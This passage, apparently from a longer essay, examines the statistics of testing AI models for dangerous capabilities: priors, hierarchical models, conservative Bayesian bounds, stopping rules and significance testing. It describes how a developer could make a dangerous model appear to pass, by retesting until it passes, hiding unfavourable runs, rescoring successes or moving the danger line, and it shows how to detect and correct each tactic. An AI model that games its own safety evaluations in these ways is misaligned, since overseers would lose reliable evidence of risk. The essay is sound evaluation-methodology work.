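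Luettgau and colleagues suggest basing priors on models from the same family or developer and on earlier evaluations in similar areas. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) does this with six "anchor" models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo onwards, which divide the ability scale into seven ranges, and calculates the probability that a new model falls in each. This may be less informative as a prior for a frontier model. The anchors' success rates rose with their release dates, so a frontier model probably belongs above the top anchor, where the method can show that it is better but not by how much.

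For the same reason, a record of past passes is a weak guide to the next model. If ten models have passed and we treat the eleventh as another random draw from the same population, a uniform prior gives it an 11/12 chance of passing. But developers try to make each model more capable than the last. Suppose three successive models have success rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. If each is tested on 20 trials, there is about an 80% chance that none of them will succeed even once, and the records would then show no sign of the rise. If the trend continues, the next model will succeed at 10% of attempts, which is twice the dangerous rate.

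General capability scores are more useful here because they aren't all zero. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the institute's February 2026 guidance, describes a statistical model that estimates capability and question difficulty together, using results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. An evaluator could relate such scores to success on easier versions of the dangerous task and extrapolate to the new model. The extrapolation may fail if the dangerous task needs a skill that the benchmarks don't measure, so the prior should be wide. Extrapolating from training compute or release date has the same weakness, and can also fail if a new training method changes the trend.

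Evidence from neighbouring tasks can matter as much as the test itself, as in the laboratory trial with 153 novices that CSIS describes. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 4 of the 77 people with AI access completed the core procedure, against 5 of the 76 with only the internet. The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people succeeded, this result is only about three times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the success rate.

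*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI access raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Someone who concluded from this, before the laboratory trial, that a doubling was three times as likely as no effect would be undecided between the two after the trial. Someone who doubted that skill at computer-based tasks carries over to laboratory work would start with lower odds of a doubling and end up fairly confident that the AI didn't help much. They disagree about how well one kind of task predicts another, which experiments can address.

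Expert forecasts can cover cases that no earlier model resembles. Before the test, a developer can ask virologists or security researchers how probable it is that the model's rate exceeds each line. It can then check their earlier forecasts against what happened. This check will be weak for the highest danger levels for some time, because few models have reached them.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates part of the prior from the evaluation data. It treats success rates on related tasks as draws from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the tasks, and pulls each task's estimated rate towards the group. This partial pooling is strongest for tasks with few trials. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when a single agent task costs hundreds of dollars to run.

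They also object to comparing a bare score with a threshold. If the threshold is 25% correct, a score of 24.9% is hardly safer than 25.1%. A posterior distribution shows how much of the probability lies on each side of the threshold.

Partial pooling can make a record of no successes much less reassuring. Suppose a model succeeds at about 30% of attempts on other biology tasks, and this justifies a Beta(3, 7) prior for the dangerous task, which has a mean of 30% and carries about as much weight as ten trials. After 0 successes in 20, the probability that the true success rate is 5% or more is 82%, compared with 34% under the uniform prior. After 0 in 100, the two probabilities are 8.6% and 0.6%. If the other tasks were nearly impossible for the model, pooling would lower the estimate instead. The evaluator therefore needs a reason to think the tasks are related, since a model may do badly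 at chemistry questions for reasons unrelated to its skill at hacking.

Some evidence suggests that hierarchical models work better than simpler methods. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at ICML in 2026, compared four ways of calculating uncertainty. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of a bootstrap that also allowed for clustering. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray use a hierarchical model that groups prompts with similar meanings, and report errors 4% to 73% smaller on tests of resistance to attack. But both papers used ordinary benchmarks or attack suites. With no successes on any related task, a hierarchical model has little data from which to estimate the common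 distribution, so its results again depend mostly on the evaluator's assumptions about that distribution.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, respond to this by using a set of priors and reporting the range of posteriors. They also weight tasks by how often users will attempt them. GPT-4o answered about 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another, so its overall reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of tasks. In their simulations, a prior centred on the true rates slightly reduced the error in small samples, but they point out that it helped only because they had chosen it well. Their method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't suit agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

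### The worst prior consistent with stated beliefs

Engineers who certify software for nuclear plants have worked for decades on what to conclude when a protection system has never failed in testing. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and others developed a method for this called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target". Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method reports the least favourable conclusion that any of them gives.

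Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. To claim with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Even under the worst prior, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than humans needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

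We can do the same in the running example, where the harmful event that software reliability calls a "failure" is a success at the dangerous task. Suppose an assessor will say only that there is a 50% chance that the rate is 1% or less. For the claim "below 5%", the worst prior puts that half at exactly 1% and the other half at exactly 5%. This is the two-rate calculation from the start of the section, so that simple calculation also gives a cautious answer. The assessor needs 72 clean trials to become 95% confident in the claim. With an initial confidence of 90% instead of 50%, the assessor would need 19 trials, and with 10%, 125.

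Which prior is worst depends on the claim. If the same assessor, after 100 clean trials, wants to predict the next 100 attempts, the worst prior puts the second half of its probability at a success rate of about 1.9% instead of 5%. A model with a 5% rate would probably have succeeded during the test, whereas a model with a 1.9% rate is more likely to pass and could still succeed later. The worst-case chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is 70%, but an assessor who reused the prior with 5% would report 64%. Zhao and colleagues warn about this mistake, which always makes the estimate too optimistic.

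Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for predictions of this kind. They also show that the detailed shape of a prior can reduce the number of clean runs needed by tens of thousands without the assessor noticing. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean runs justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will be clean too. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, the same claim requires between 39,000 and 47,000 clean runs, depending on where the ranges begin and end.

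Their formula also covers a prior that gives some probability to a system having no faults at all. If an assessor puts half the prior probability on complete inability and leaves the rest unspecified, the worst-case chance of a success in the next 100 attempts is 17%, compared with 0.5% if the rest is uniform. Even 17% is much lower than 50%, so a justified belief in inability helps. But the assessor would need an argument other than the clean record for giving inability that much prior probability.

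The method can also show how far a clean record for one version supports confidence in the next. Zhao and colleagues take a car that has driven the required 69 million miles without a death and ask how many more miles an updated version must drive. If the assessor is certain that the update is no more dangerous, it needs none. With 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and with 80% confidence about 170 million, more than the original car needed. At 10% confidence or less, the guaranteed support is zero, whatever the mileage. It is reasonable to assume that a new car is no more dangerous when its makers are trying to reduce crashes. For a dangerous capability the opposite is often true, because a more capable model will probably succeed more often, so a predecessor's pass may guarantee nothing about the new model.

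### Can a developer assume that its model is safe?

Fisher dismissed degrees of belief as "mere psychological tendencies" of no use to science, and thought people rarely have the reliable information needed to choose a prior that isn't arbitrary. In a release decision, the developer may also want a particular answer. A developer who starts 95% sure that the rate is 1% or less doesn't need to test at all to reach 95%, and one who starts at 90% needs only the 20-trial test, even under the worst prior. That test raises the second developer's confidence by five percentage points, but a reader who sees only "95%" can't tell how much of it came from the test.

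Luettgau and colleagues reply that a Bayesian has to state the prior openly, so others can criticise it. This helps, but an unjustified prior can still do harm when it is stated openly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that a prior that misrepresents what the assessor knows can make an assessment "dangerously optimistic".

A stronger reply is a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the conclusion changes with the prior. The table gives the conclusion under five priors, including one that a sceptical reviewer might choose.

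| Prior | Rate of 5% or more, after 0 in 20 | Rate of 5% or more, after 0 in 100 | A success in the next 100 attempts, after 0 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on zero, half uniform | 1.5% | below 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Half on zero, half uniform up to 10% | 7.7% | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| Uniform | 34% | 0.6% | 50% |
| Beta(3, 7), from related tasks | 82% | 8.6% | 86% |
| Ten to one on a rate of 5% over 1% | 81% | 14% | 68% |

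After 20 clean trials, people with different priors can reasonably disagree about whether the model is dangerous. After 100, all five priors give at least an 86% probability that its success rate is below 5%. Their predictions about whether any user will succeed still differ widely, so a developer with 100 clean trials can defend a claim that the rate is below 5% much more easily than a claim that users will never succeed.

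A developer can also avoid choosing a prior by reporting how favourable one would have to be. If the only possible rates are 1%, which is tolerable, and 5%, which is not, anyone who gave the 1% rate at least a 24% chance beforehand will be at least 95% confident in it after 100 clean trials. With only 20 clean trials, they would have needed to give it at least an 89% chance. Each reader can then judge whether their own prior probability is high enough, or a regulator can set one before anyone sees the result.

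A model can still pass the test when a sceptic sets the prior. A reviewer who starts out 99.9% sure that the rate is 5%, and not a tolerable 1%, will be 95% sure that it is 1% after 239 clean trials. No number of clean trials would persuade a reviewer who gives the 1% rate zero probability, but that reviewer has no reason to ask for a test.

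## Whether repeated, stopped and selected tests change the meaning of a pass

A developer who reports 1 success in 93 trials has not said why the testers stopped at 93, or whether they had run the test before. Error statisticians need this history because it affects how often the procedure would pass a dangerous model. Likelihoodists and many Bayesians think most of it is irrelevant once they have all the results.

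Their reason is the likelihood principle. As Mayo states it in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013), if the results of two experiments on the same unknown quantity give proportional likelihood functions, they should lead to the same inference about it. This goes further than the law of likelihood, because it implies that nothing about the experiment beyond the likelihood function matters to the inference.

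### One success in 93 trials

Suppose two developers each record 92 failures and then one success. The first planned to run exactly 93 trials, and the second planned to stop at the first success. Both want to reject a success rate of 5%, so each calculates a p-value, which here is the probability that a model with a 5% success rate would give a result at least as reassuring as the one observed.

For the first developer, the results at least as reassuring as the one observed are zero or one success in 93 trials. Their combined probability is 0.95^93 + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95^92, or 0.050. For the second, they are waits of 93 or more trials for the first success. Such a wait requires 92 failures in a row, which has a probability of 0.95^92, or 0.009. If a gate requires a p-value below 1%, only the second developer's model passes, although the two logs are identical.

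Under the first plan, the likelihood of a rate p is 93p(1 − p)^92, because the success could have come on any of the 93 trials. Under the second plan, it is p(1 − p)^92. The factor of 93 cancels when we compare two rates, so the result favours 1% over 5% by 8.9 to 1 under either plan, and a Bayesian multiplies the prior odds by 8.9.

If the second developer had also set a limit of 100 trials and the model never succeeded, the plan makes no difference to an error statistician. The p-value is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, the same as for 100 planned trials.

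Some reasons for stopping still matter under the likelihood principle. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a stopping rule can be ignored only if it doesn't depend on the unknown quantity itself. A rule that depends only on the results so far can be ignored, according to *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020). But suppose a tester stops after 20 failures because a colleague tells her that the model is starting to succeed in another laboratory. Her decision to stop is then evidence about the success rate, and a Bayesian has to take it into account.

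Some Bayesians also break the principle through their choice of prior. The Jeffreys prior, a popular default, depends on the design of the experiment. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) points out that an experiment with a fixed number of trials has a different Jeffreys prior from one that runs until a fixed number of successes. In our example, the posterior probability that the rate is above 5% is 2.3% under the first plan and 0.9% under the second.

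### Birnbaum's argument

It does seem odd that two identical logs could mean different things because of what the testers would have done if the results had been different. The statistician John Pratt made fun of this with a story about an engineer who measures the voltage of some electron tubes. All the readings are below 100 volts, the most his meter can show. His statistician wants to redo the analysis because the meter would have cut off higher readings. He relents when he hears that the engineer has a better meter, then changes his mind again when he learns that the better meter was broken that day, even though no reading had been high enough to need it.

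In 1962, the statistician Allan Birnbaum tried to derive the likelihood principle from two ideas that error statisticians also accept. One is conditionality. If a coin toss decides whether we measure something with a precise instrument or a crude one, we should judge the measurement by the instrument we actually used. The other is sufficiency, which lets us replace an experiment's results with a summary that loses no information about the unknown quantity.

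We can apply the argument to the two developers by imagining that a coin toss had decided which plan to follow. In this combined experiment, the summary "1 success in 93 trials" loses no information by omitting the plan, because the likelihoods are proportional. The two results therefore mean the same thing, by sufficiency. Each also means what it would have meant if its own plan had been the only one, by conditionality. It seems to follow that the plan never affects what a result means.

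Mayo objects that the two steps use different calculations. In the combined experiment, the p-value is the average of 0.050 and 0.009, or about 0.03, whichever plan we followed. Under conditionality, we then use only the plan we followed instead of averaging, which gives 0.050 or 0.009 again. She concludes that an error statistician can accept both ideas and still reject the likelihood principle.

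Other statisticians disagree with Mayo. *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) attributes her main objection to a misunderstanding, and Gandenberger has published a new proof of the principle that tries to avoid some of the earlier objections. Birnbaum himself gave up the principle within a few years because, in words quoted in Mayo's *Rejoinder* (2014), it allows interpretations that "can be seriously misleading with high probability".

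A regulator doesn't have to wait for this dispute to end, because even someone who accepts the principle can ask how often a rule would let dangerous models through.

### Testing until the model passes

Birnbaum's worry is clearest when a developer keeps adding trials until the p-value falls below 5%. The model passes after 59 trials if it has had no successes, and otherwise gets further chances at 93 trials with one success, 124 with two, 153 with three and 181 with four. A model with a 5% success rate has at most a 5% chance of meeting each condition on its own, but a 12% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the developer keeps adding trials indefinitely, the model is certain to pass eventually. Planned sequential tests avoid this by using stricter conditions each time the results are checked.

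Bayesians have long claimed that their methods are immune to this problem. In 1963, Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage wrote that one may collect data until a point has been proven or "the data collector runs out of time, money, or patience". *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) argues that stopping this way does no harm to a Bayes factor, even if undisclosed, whereas with p-values undisclosed stopping is cheating. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio in which a hypothesis may cover many rates, weighted by a prior.

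*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) separates three meanings of this claim. The first is that the posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule. The second is that the posterior is calibrated whatever the stopping rule. If the prior correctly describes the population the models come from, then nine in ten of the models that a Bayesian gives 9 to 1 odds of being tolerable will be tolerable.

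The third meaning is the evidential reading's 1/k limit on the probability of misleading evidence. If a developer stops only when the result favours a 1% rate over a 5% rate by 20 to 1, a model with a 5% rate will pass at most 5% of the time. In this case the limit also holds for every rate above 5%, because more frequent successes lower the ratio.

The limit is weaker when the dangerous hypothesis covers many rates. Suppose that under this hypothesis the rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 100%, and the developer compares it with a rate of exactly 1%. After only 12 clean trials, the Bayes factor is 21 to 1 in favour of 1%, because at most of the dangerous rates the model would probably have succeeded at least once. But a model with a rate of exactly 5% would produce 12 clean trials 54% of the time. The limit of 5% still holds on average over the dangerous rates, but the chance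 of a misleading result can be much higher for a model near the danger line.

Hendriksen and colleagues therefore advise caution when the stakes are high and people have chosen their priors partly for convenience. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) directs the same warning at "pragmatic" Bayesians, who use default priors that they wouldn't bet on. The stakes are high when a developer releases a model that might help someone make a weapon. A developer that wants to stop testing when the Bayes factor is high enough should first calculate how often a model at exactly 5% would pass.

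### Reporting only the clean run

All of these Bayesian defences depend on the analyst having every trial. But a developer could run the 20-trial test three times and report any clean run as if it were the only one. A model with a 5% success rate has a 36% chance of a clean record in one run, but a 74% chance of at least one in three runs, since 1 − 0.64^3 = 0.74.

If the developer discloses all three runs, likelihoodists and Bayesians can pool them. With one success in each of the other two runs, the pooled record of 2 successes in 60 trials would favour the dangerous rate by 2.3 to 1, whereas the clean run alone favours the tolerable rate by the same ratio. An error statistician can also use the pooled record, but needs to know whether the developer had planned three runs or would have stopped after a clean one.

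If the developer hides the other runs, all three schools get the wrong answer. The likelihoodist reports a likelihood ratio of 2.3 to 1 in the wrong direction, the Bayesian updates on that ratio, and the error statistician calculates a missed-danger rate of 36% for a procedure whose real rate is 74%.

A reader who knows about the selection but can't see the other runs can still correct for it. The reader has learned that at least one of three runs was clean, which has a probability of 99.4% at the tolerable rate and 74% at the dangerous rate, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.35. Correcting for selective reporting is consistent with the likelihood principle, because selection changes what the reader has observed and therefore changes the likelihood. If the developer would have kept going until some run was clean, the ratio is 1 and the report provides no evidence.

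Selection weakens the evidence less when tests are larger. With three runs of 100 trials, a dangerous model has a 1.8% chance of at least one clean record, and the ratio falls from 62 to 42 for a reader who knows about the selection.

Published reports often leave out even simpler facts. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures from frontier developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, the rates they want to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before testing. This would help readers of every statistical school, since registering a plan for one run makes it harder to hide additional runs.

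A developer could also run 20 trials on each of ten capabilities and highlight one with a clean record. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a Bayesian doesn't need to adjust for this selection. Senn (2008) explains that a posterior already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether we chose the quantity in advance or because of the results. With even prior odds and unrelated capabilities, a clean record gives a 70% probability that the rate is tolerable, however many other capabilities the developer tested. But if all ten capabilities were dangerous, the developer would still have a 99% chance of finding at least one clean record.

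Senn returned to the puzzle in *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013) and looked for the explanation in what it means to hold a prior. A strict Bayesian must be willing to bet on the prior now and can't revise it in light of the data. If someone would trust the clean record less after learning that the model had succeeded at the other nine tasks, they never believed that the capabilities were unrelated. They need a prior that links the capabilities, such as the hierarchical models of the previous section.

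### The dispute over severe Bayesian tests

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, think a Bayesian can keep the likelihood principle and still demand severe tests. They concede that a Bayes factor is the same whether or not the test was severe. In their view, severity belongs in the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment.

They want hypotheses that make specific predictions. In one of their examples, the success rate under a vague hypothesis is below 50% for one treatment and above 50% for another. Under a specific hypothesis, the rates are 20–30% and 70–80%. When the data fit both hypotheses perfectly, the specific one gets a Bayes factor of 4.4 with four patients per treatment, while the vague one gets only 3.9 with twenty patients per treatment.

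Van Dongen and colleagues also want researchers to calculate, before collecting data, how often the experiment would produce misleading evidence. With 36 people in each of two groups and a real effect of moderate size, a test that counts Bayes factors above 3 as evidence would wrongly support "no effect" 9.6% of the time and be inconclusive 55% of the time. With 190 in each group, these figures fall to 0.2% and 1%. They conclude that we have evidence for a claim if and only if the Bayes factor is high enough and the test had a low probability of producing misleading evidence for that claim. The 20-trial test cannot meet this standard, because even a clean record gives a Bayes factor of only 2.3.

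Mayo, in *Severe Testing* (2025), replies that the second condition contradicts the likelihood principle. If the Bayes factor contains all the evidence once the data are collected, a poor design can't weaken that evidence. She gives the example of a medical researcher who finds no benefit in a trial and then searches the data for a subgroup of patients who did better. The selected subgroup may have a high Bayes factor even though the search would probably have found such a subgroup if the drug were useless.

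A developer could do something similar by changing what counts as success. If a model succeeded three times in 100 trials, the developer might try stricter scoring rules until none of the three counted. The record would then be 0 in 100, with a ratio of 62 to 1. A careful Bayesian would answer that the original scores are also data, and that the stricter rule measures a different success rate. That is a good answer if the reader has the original scores, but a Bayes factor for the new scores doesn't show that the trials were ever scored differently.

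Mayo also turns her objection to likelihood ratios against Bayes factors, since the better supported of two hypotheses may still be poorly tested.

Van Dongen and colleagues also criticize Mayo's severity. In her example of a leak at a water plant, the normal temperature is 150 degrees Fahrenheit, 153 is an emergency, and the average of 100 measurements is 152, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true mean is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16. Van Dongen and colleagues note that the severity would still be 0.16 if the normal temperature were 100, although a reading of 152 would then be alarming. Mayo answers that the test would show overwhelmingly that the water was hotter than normal, and might make us suspect a broken thermometer, but would still be poor evidence that the water was above 153. I think she is right about the evidence, but the alarm is still a reason to act,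 because we can act on a danger before we have established it.

The two sides ask for much the same test when a developer fixes its two rates, scoring rule and number of trials in advance and reports everything. They disagree when someone makes these choices after seeing the results. Mayo proposes that Bayesians keep their Bayes factors but also report, even if only qualitatively, how severely the test probed the claim. That report depends on disclosure too. An error statistician who doesn't know that the developer changed the scoring will calculate a severity of 0.994 for "below 5%" from the same 100 failures.

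### Several capabilities at once

A developer that tests ten capabilities has ten chances to make a mistake. If all ten are dangerous and passing requires no successes in 59 trials, each has a 4.8% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 39%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose the Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testing many capabilities.

Bonferroni's method divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5% across ten tests, each test gets 0.5%, which raises the number of clean trials each test needs from 59 to 104. The method works even if the tests are related.

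Whether the developer needs a correction depends on the claim. Suppose it will claim only that all ten rates are below 5%, and only if all ten tests pass. If that claim is false, at least one capability has a rate of 5% or more. The developer can make the false claim only if that capability passes its test, which happens at most 4.8% of the time, regardless of the other nine results. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, and it needs no correction.

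Ten separate claims are different, because the developer might announce that the model is below the threshold for one capability after it has failed on the other nine. If each pass has its own consequence, such as removing the safeguards for that capability, a correction for multiple tests limits the chance that any removal is a mistake.

Simes's method is less demanding when many tests pass. Under Yosef Hochberg's 1988 version for separate claims, all ten claims stand if every p-value is below 5%, so ten clean records of 59 trials are enough. If one test fails, the other nine claims stand if their p-values are below 2.5%, which requires 72 clean trials each. The tests must be independent or related in certain ways, which a developer may find hard to show if it used the same prompts and tools throughout.

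The single claim needs no correction, but models with tolerable success rates often don't pass the tests it requires. A model with a 1% success rate on all ten tasks passes only if it fails all 590 trials, 59 per task, which happens 0.3% of the time. A model with a 0.1% rate passes 55% of the time. With 181 trials per task and up to four successes allowed on each, the model with the 1% rate would pass all ten tests 69% of the time, but this takes 1,810 trials.

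Bayesians don't correct for the number of tests, but they find it harder to support the claim that all ten capabilities are tolerable than the claim that each one is, taken separately. Suppose that each capability's rate is either 1% (tolerable) or 5% (dangerous), with even odds, and that the capabilities are unrelated. After 59 clean trials each, every capability has a 92% probability of being tolerable, but the probability that all ten are is only 43%. With 104 clean trials each, the probability for all ten rises to 87%. After ten clean 59-trial tests, an error statistician can accept that all ten rates are below 5%, while a Bayesian with this prior thinks it more likely than not that at least one of the ten capabilities is dangerous.

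## Confusions from hybrid significance testing in reports of a pass

An error statistician and a Bayesian can draw different conclusions from ten clean tests while each follows a consistent theory, but many test reports follow no single theory. Scientists usually learn significance testing as one method, although it combines the ideas of Ronald Fisher with those of Neyman and Pearson, who disagreed with him about what a test is for. A report that takes its number from one approach and its interpretation from the other can make a claim that neither supports.

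### Two theories of testing

Fisher's significance test has only one hypothesis, the null, and he took a small p-value as evidence against it. For example, if the null is a 5% success rate, 100 clean trials give a p-value of 0.6%. Hubbard and Bayarri (2003), in *Confusion over Measures of Evidence (p's) versus Errors (α's)*, quote Fisher's reasoning about small p-values: "Either an exceptionally rare chance has occurred or the theory is not true". Fisher specified no alternative hypothesis, so his theory does not include the probability of failing to detect a true alternative.

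Fisher drew no conclusion from a non-significant result. In 1935 he described experimenters as prepared to ignore such results, which is different from accepting the null. He also wrote in 1926 that a scientific fact is established only if a properly designed experiment "rarely fails" to reach the chosen level of significance. By that standard, one clean record counts as a single experiment, however many trials it contains.

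Neyman and Pearson's test has two hypotheses, and the experimenter fixes the error rates before seeing any data. *Mindless statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2004) gives the example of a manufacturer of metal plates for medical instruments. The plates should average 8 mm across, and an average of 10 mm would endanger patients. She thinks it worse to miss a fault than to stop production for nothing, so she accepts a false alarm on one good day in ten but a miss on only one bad day in a thousand. These rates determine how many plates she has to measure each day. When the sample points to 10 mm, she stops production without necessarily believing there is a fault.

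A p-value therefore describes one result, while Neyman and Pearson's error rates describe a test and stay the same whatever result it gives.

### The null ritual

In the 1950s, psychology textbooks began to present Fisher's theory and Neyman and Pearson's theory as one, usually without attributing it to anyone. Gigerenzer calls the result the "null ritual", in which the researcher sets up a null hypothesis of no difference, specifies no alternative, rejects the null if the p-value is below 5%, and does this every time. Testing a null hypothesis without an alternative comes from Fisher, and the yes-or-no decision comes from Neyman and Pearson. Neither camp would have accepted following the same procedure every time, since both opposed doing statistics mechanically.

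Gigerenzer once asked the man who wrote a leading textbook why its later editions omitted the chapter on Bayesian statistics and the only sentence that mentioned rival theories. The man, who also confessed to being a Bayesian at heart, blamed his colleagues, his university and a publisher who wanted a single recipe.

Because of the merger, "level of significance" has three meanings: a conventional 5%, an error rate that the researcher chose beforehand by weighing the consequences of errors, or the exact p-value. Gigerenzer's imaginary Dr. Publish-Perish waits for his data, rounds the p-value up to the next conventional level and reports that level as if he had chosen it in advance, so the number he reports is neither an exact p-value nor an error rate.

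Replication Index's *The Mythical Marriage of Fisher and Neyman-Pearson*, a blog post from October 2025, disputes this history and argues that psychologists' practice was never a hybrid but "pure Fisher." On this account, the fixed 5% level came from the days before computers, when researchers used printed tables that listed only a few critical values. Textbooks mentioned Type II errors but never tied them to a specific alternative hypothesis. Few psychologists calculated power, even after Jacob Cohen urged them to in 1962, and over 90% of the studies in their journals reported success. The post grew out of a long conversation with ChatGPT. A commenter objects that psychology departments do teach alternative hypotheses, which Fisher never used, and that Gigerenzer's complaint was precisely that the hybrid is inconsistent.

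The two sides mostly agree about what researchers do. Gigerenzer also observes that textbooks tend to drop power and effect sizes once the worked examples begin. The label "pure Fisher" fits Fisher's 1935 views fairly well, but by 1956 he had rejected the routine use of a 5% level, so the ritual doesn't match his later view either.

The blog's version has the harsher consequence for a developer. If researchers have only Fisher's test, a non-significant result supports no conclusion, including a pass. Neyman and Pearson allow a tester to accept a hypothesis, but only after calculating how often the test would miss a stated alternative. Inferring safety from non-significance alone relies on their rule for accepting a hypothesis but skips the calculation it requires.

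### Misreadings of a single result

Hybrid significance testing can do more harm in a report of a pass than in psychology. Psychologists usually hope to reject the null hypothesis, and journals seldom publish results that fail to reject it. A developer whose null hypothesis is "tolerable" hopes not to reject it, and may release a model because of that result.

Suppose the model succeeds once in 20 trials. With the tolerable rate as the null, the p-value is 0.18, so the result is not significant. A developer that then reports the capability as absent contradicts its own data, because the model did the task once. If the model never succeeds, the p-value is 1, since every possible result is at least as extreme as no successes. This p-value doesn't measure support for the null, because it is the same whether the model was tested once or 1,000 times.

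Another mistake is to read the 5% level as the probability that a model that passed is dangerous. That probability also depends on how common dangerous models are. If dangerous models have a 5% success rate, tolerable ones have a 1% rate, and the two are equally common among the models tested, 8% of those that pass the rule of 59 clean trials are dangerous. If there are ten dangerous models for every tolerable one, 47% of those that pass are dangerous. Fisher deliberately designed his test to avoid assigning probabilities to hypotheses, so a p-value is not the probability that the null is true.

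Hubbard and Bayarri's main concern is that people report a p-value as the error rate of the test. A developer does this if its rule allows up to one success in 100 trials, which gives a missed-danger rate of 3.7%, but it reports an error rate of 0.6% because it saw no successes. Gigerenzer makes the same point with a test whose error rates both stay at 10% whether the p-value is 0.06 or 0.001.

Mayo treats a p-value as a kind of error probability, that of a hypothetical test whose cut-off is the observed result. A developer can legitimately use a p-value this way if it labels it correctly, but the hypothetical test is not the one the developer used as its gate.

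Calculating power from the observed result causes similar confusion. The usual method assumes that the observed success rate is the true one and calculates how often the test would then reject its null. If the model never succeeded, the observed rate is zero. When the null is "tolerable", a model with a true rate of zero never triggers an alarm, so the calculated power is 0%. When the null is "dangerous" and the test is large enough for zero successes to reject it, such a model always passes, so the calculated power is 100%. Both figures are the same whether the developer ran 100 trials or 10,000, so they don't measure how good the test was. The useful calculation uses the alternative the developer chose before the test.

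A developer can also choose the danger line after seeing the score. Suppose a model succeeds twice in 100 trials. The 95% upper bound is 6.2%, so the model fails at a danger line of 5% but passes at 7%. If the developer always draws the line just above the upper bound, every model passes, including one that succeeds nine times in ten. The upper bound is still valid, because its calculation doesn't depend on the line. A developer whose model fails can therefore legitimately report "at most 6.2%" and let readers judge whether that is low enough.

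Thresholds sometimes have to change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy since the last report. Such a revision is compatible with sound testing if the developer dates it and shows how recent models perform under both the old and new thresholds.

A case is harder to judge when the threshold stays fixed but the developer discounts the test. Claude Mythos 5.1, in a version with reduced safety training, scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the evaluation appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both are good reasons for doubt, but Anthropic knew before the test that the targets were simulated. It would be useful to know whether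 Anthropic would also have classified a score below the range as inconclusive. If it would have counted a low score as a pass, the test could only have served as evidence of safety.

### No significant difference from the previous model

Developers often compare a new model with one they have already released. Suppose the old model had no successes in 20 trials and the new one had three in 20. Fisher's exact test is the standard way to compare such small counts. If the models are equally capable, any three of the 40 trials are equally likely to be the successful ones. There are 9,880 ways to choose three trials from 40, and 1,140 of them take all three from the new model's 20, so the probability that all three successes belong to the new model is 11.5%. The probability that all three belong to the old model is the same, and the two-sided p-value is the sum, 0.23.

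So a report could truthfully say that there is no significant difference. But the 95% upper bound on the new model's success rate is 34%, and its observed rate of 15% is three times the danger line. Testing the new model alone against the tolerable rate gives a p-value of 0.001. For a likelihoodist, the three successes favour the dangerous rate over the tolerable one by 62 to 1, which is as strong as the evidence that 100 clean trials provide in the other direction. The comparison makes an alarming result look harmless because it brings in uncertainty about the old model, whose rate could have been as high as 13.9%. The test therefore has to allow for the possibility that both models are about equally dangerous.

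If each model gets 20 trials and the old model never succeeds, the new one needs five successes for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. A model that succeeds at one attempt in five will get fewer than five successes 63% of the time. The developer would therefore report no significant difference more often than not, even if the capability had risen from nothing to four times the danger line.

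The problem grows when evaluators compare each model only with its predecessor. If four successive models succeed 0, 3, 8 and 14 times in 20 trials each, the p-values for the three comparisons are 0.23, 0.16 and 0.11. No release differs significantly from the one before, although the success rate has risen from 0% to 70%. Comparing the last model with the first would show the change.

A significant difference can be just as misleading in a large test. If the old model succeeds 10 times in 10,000 trials and the new one 30 times, the p-value is about 0.002, but both models are far below the tolerable rate of 1%. A significance test checks whether the data can distinguish the two models, but a release decision depends on the size of the difference and the new model's success rate.

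### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

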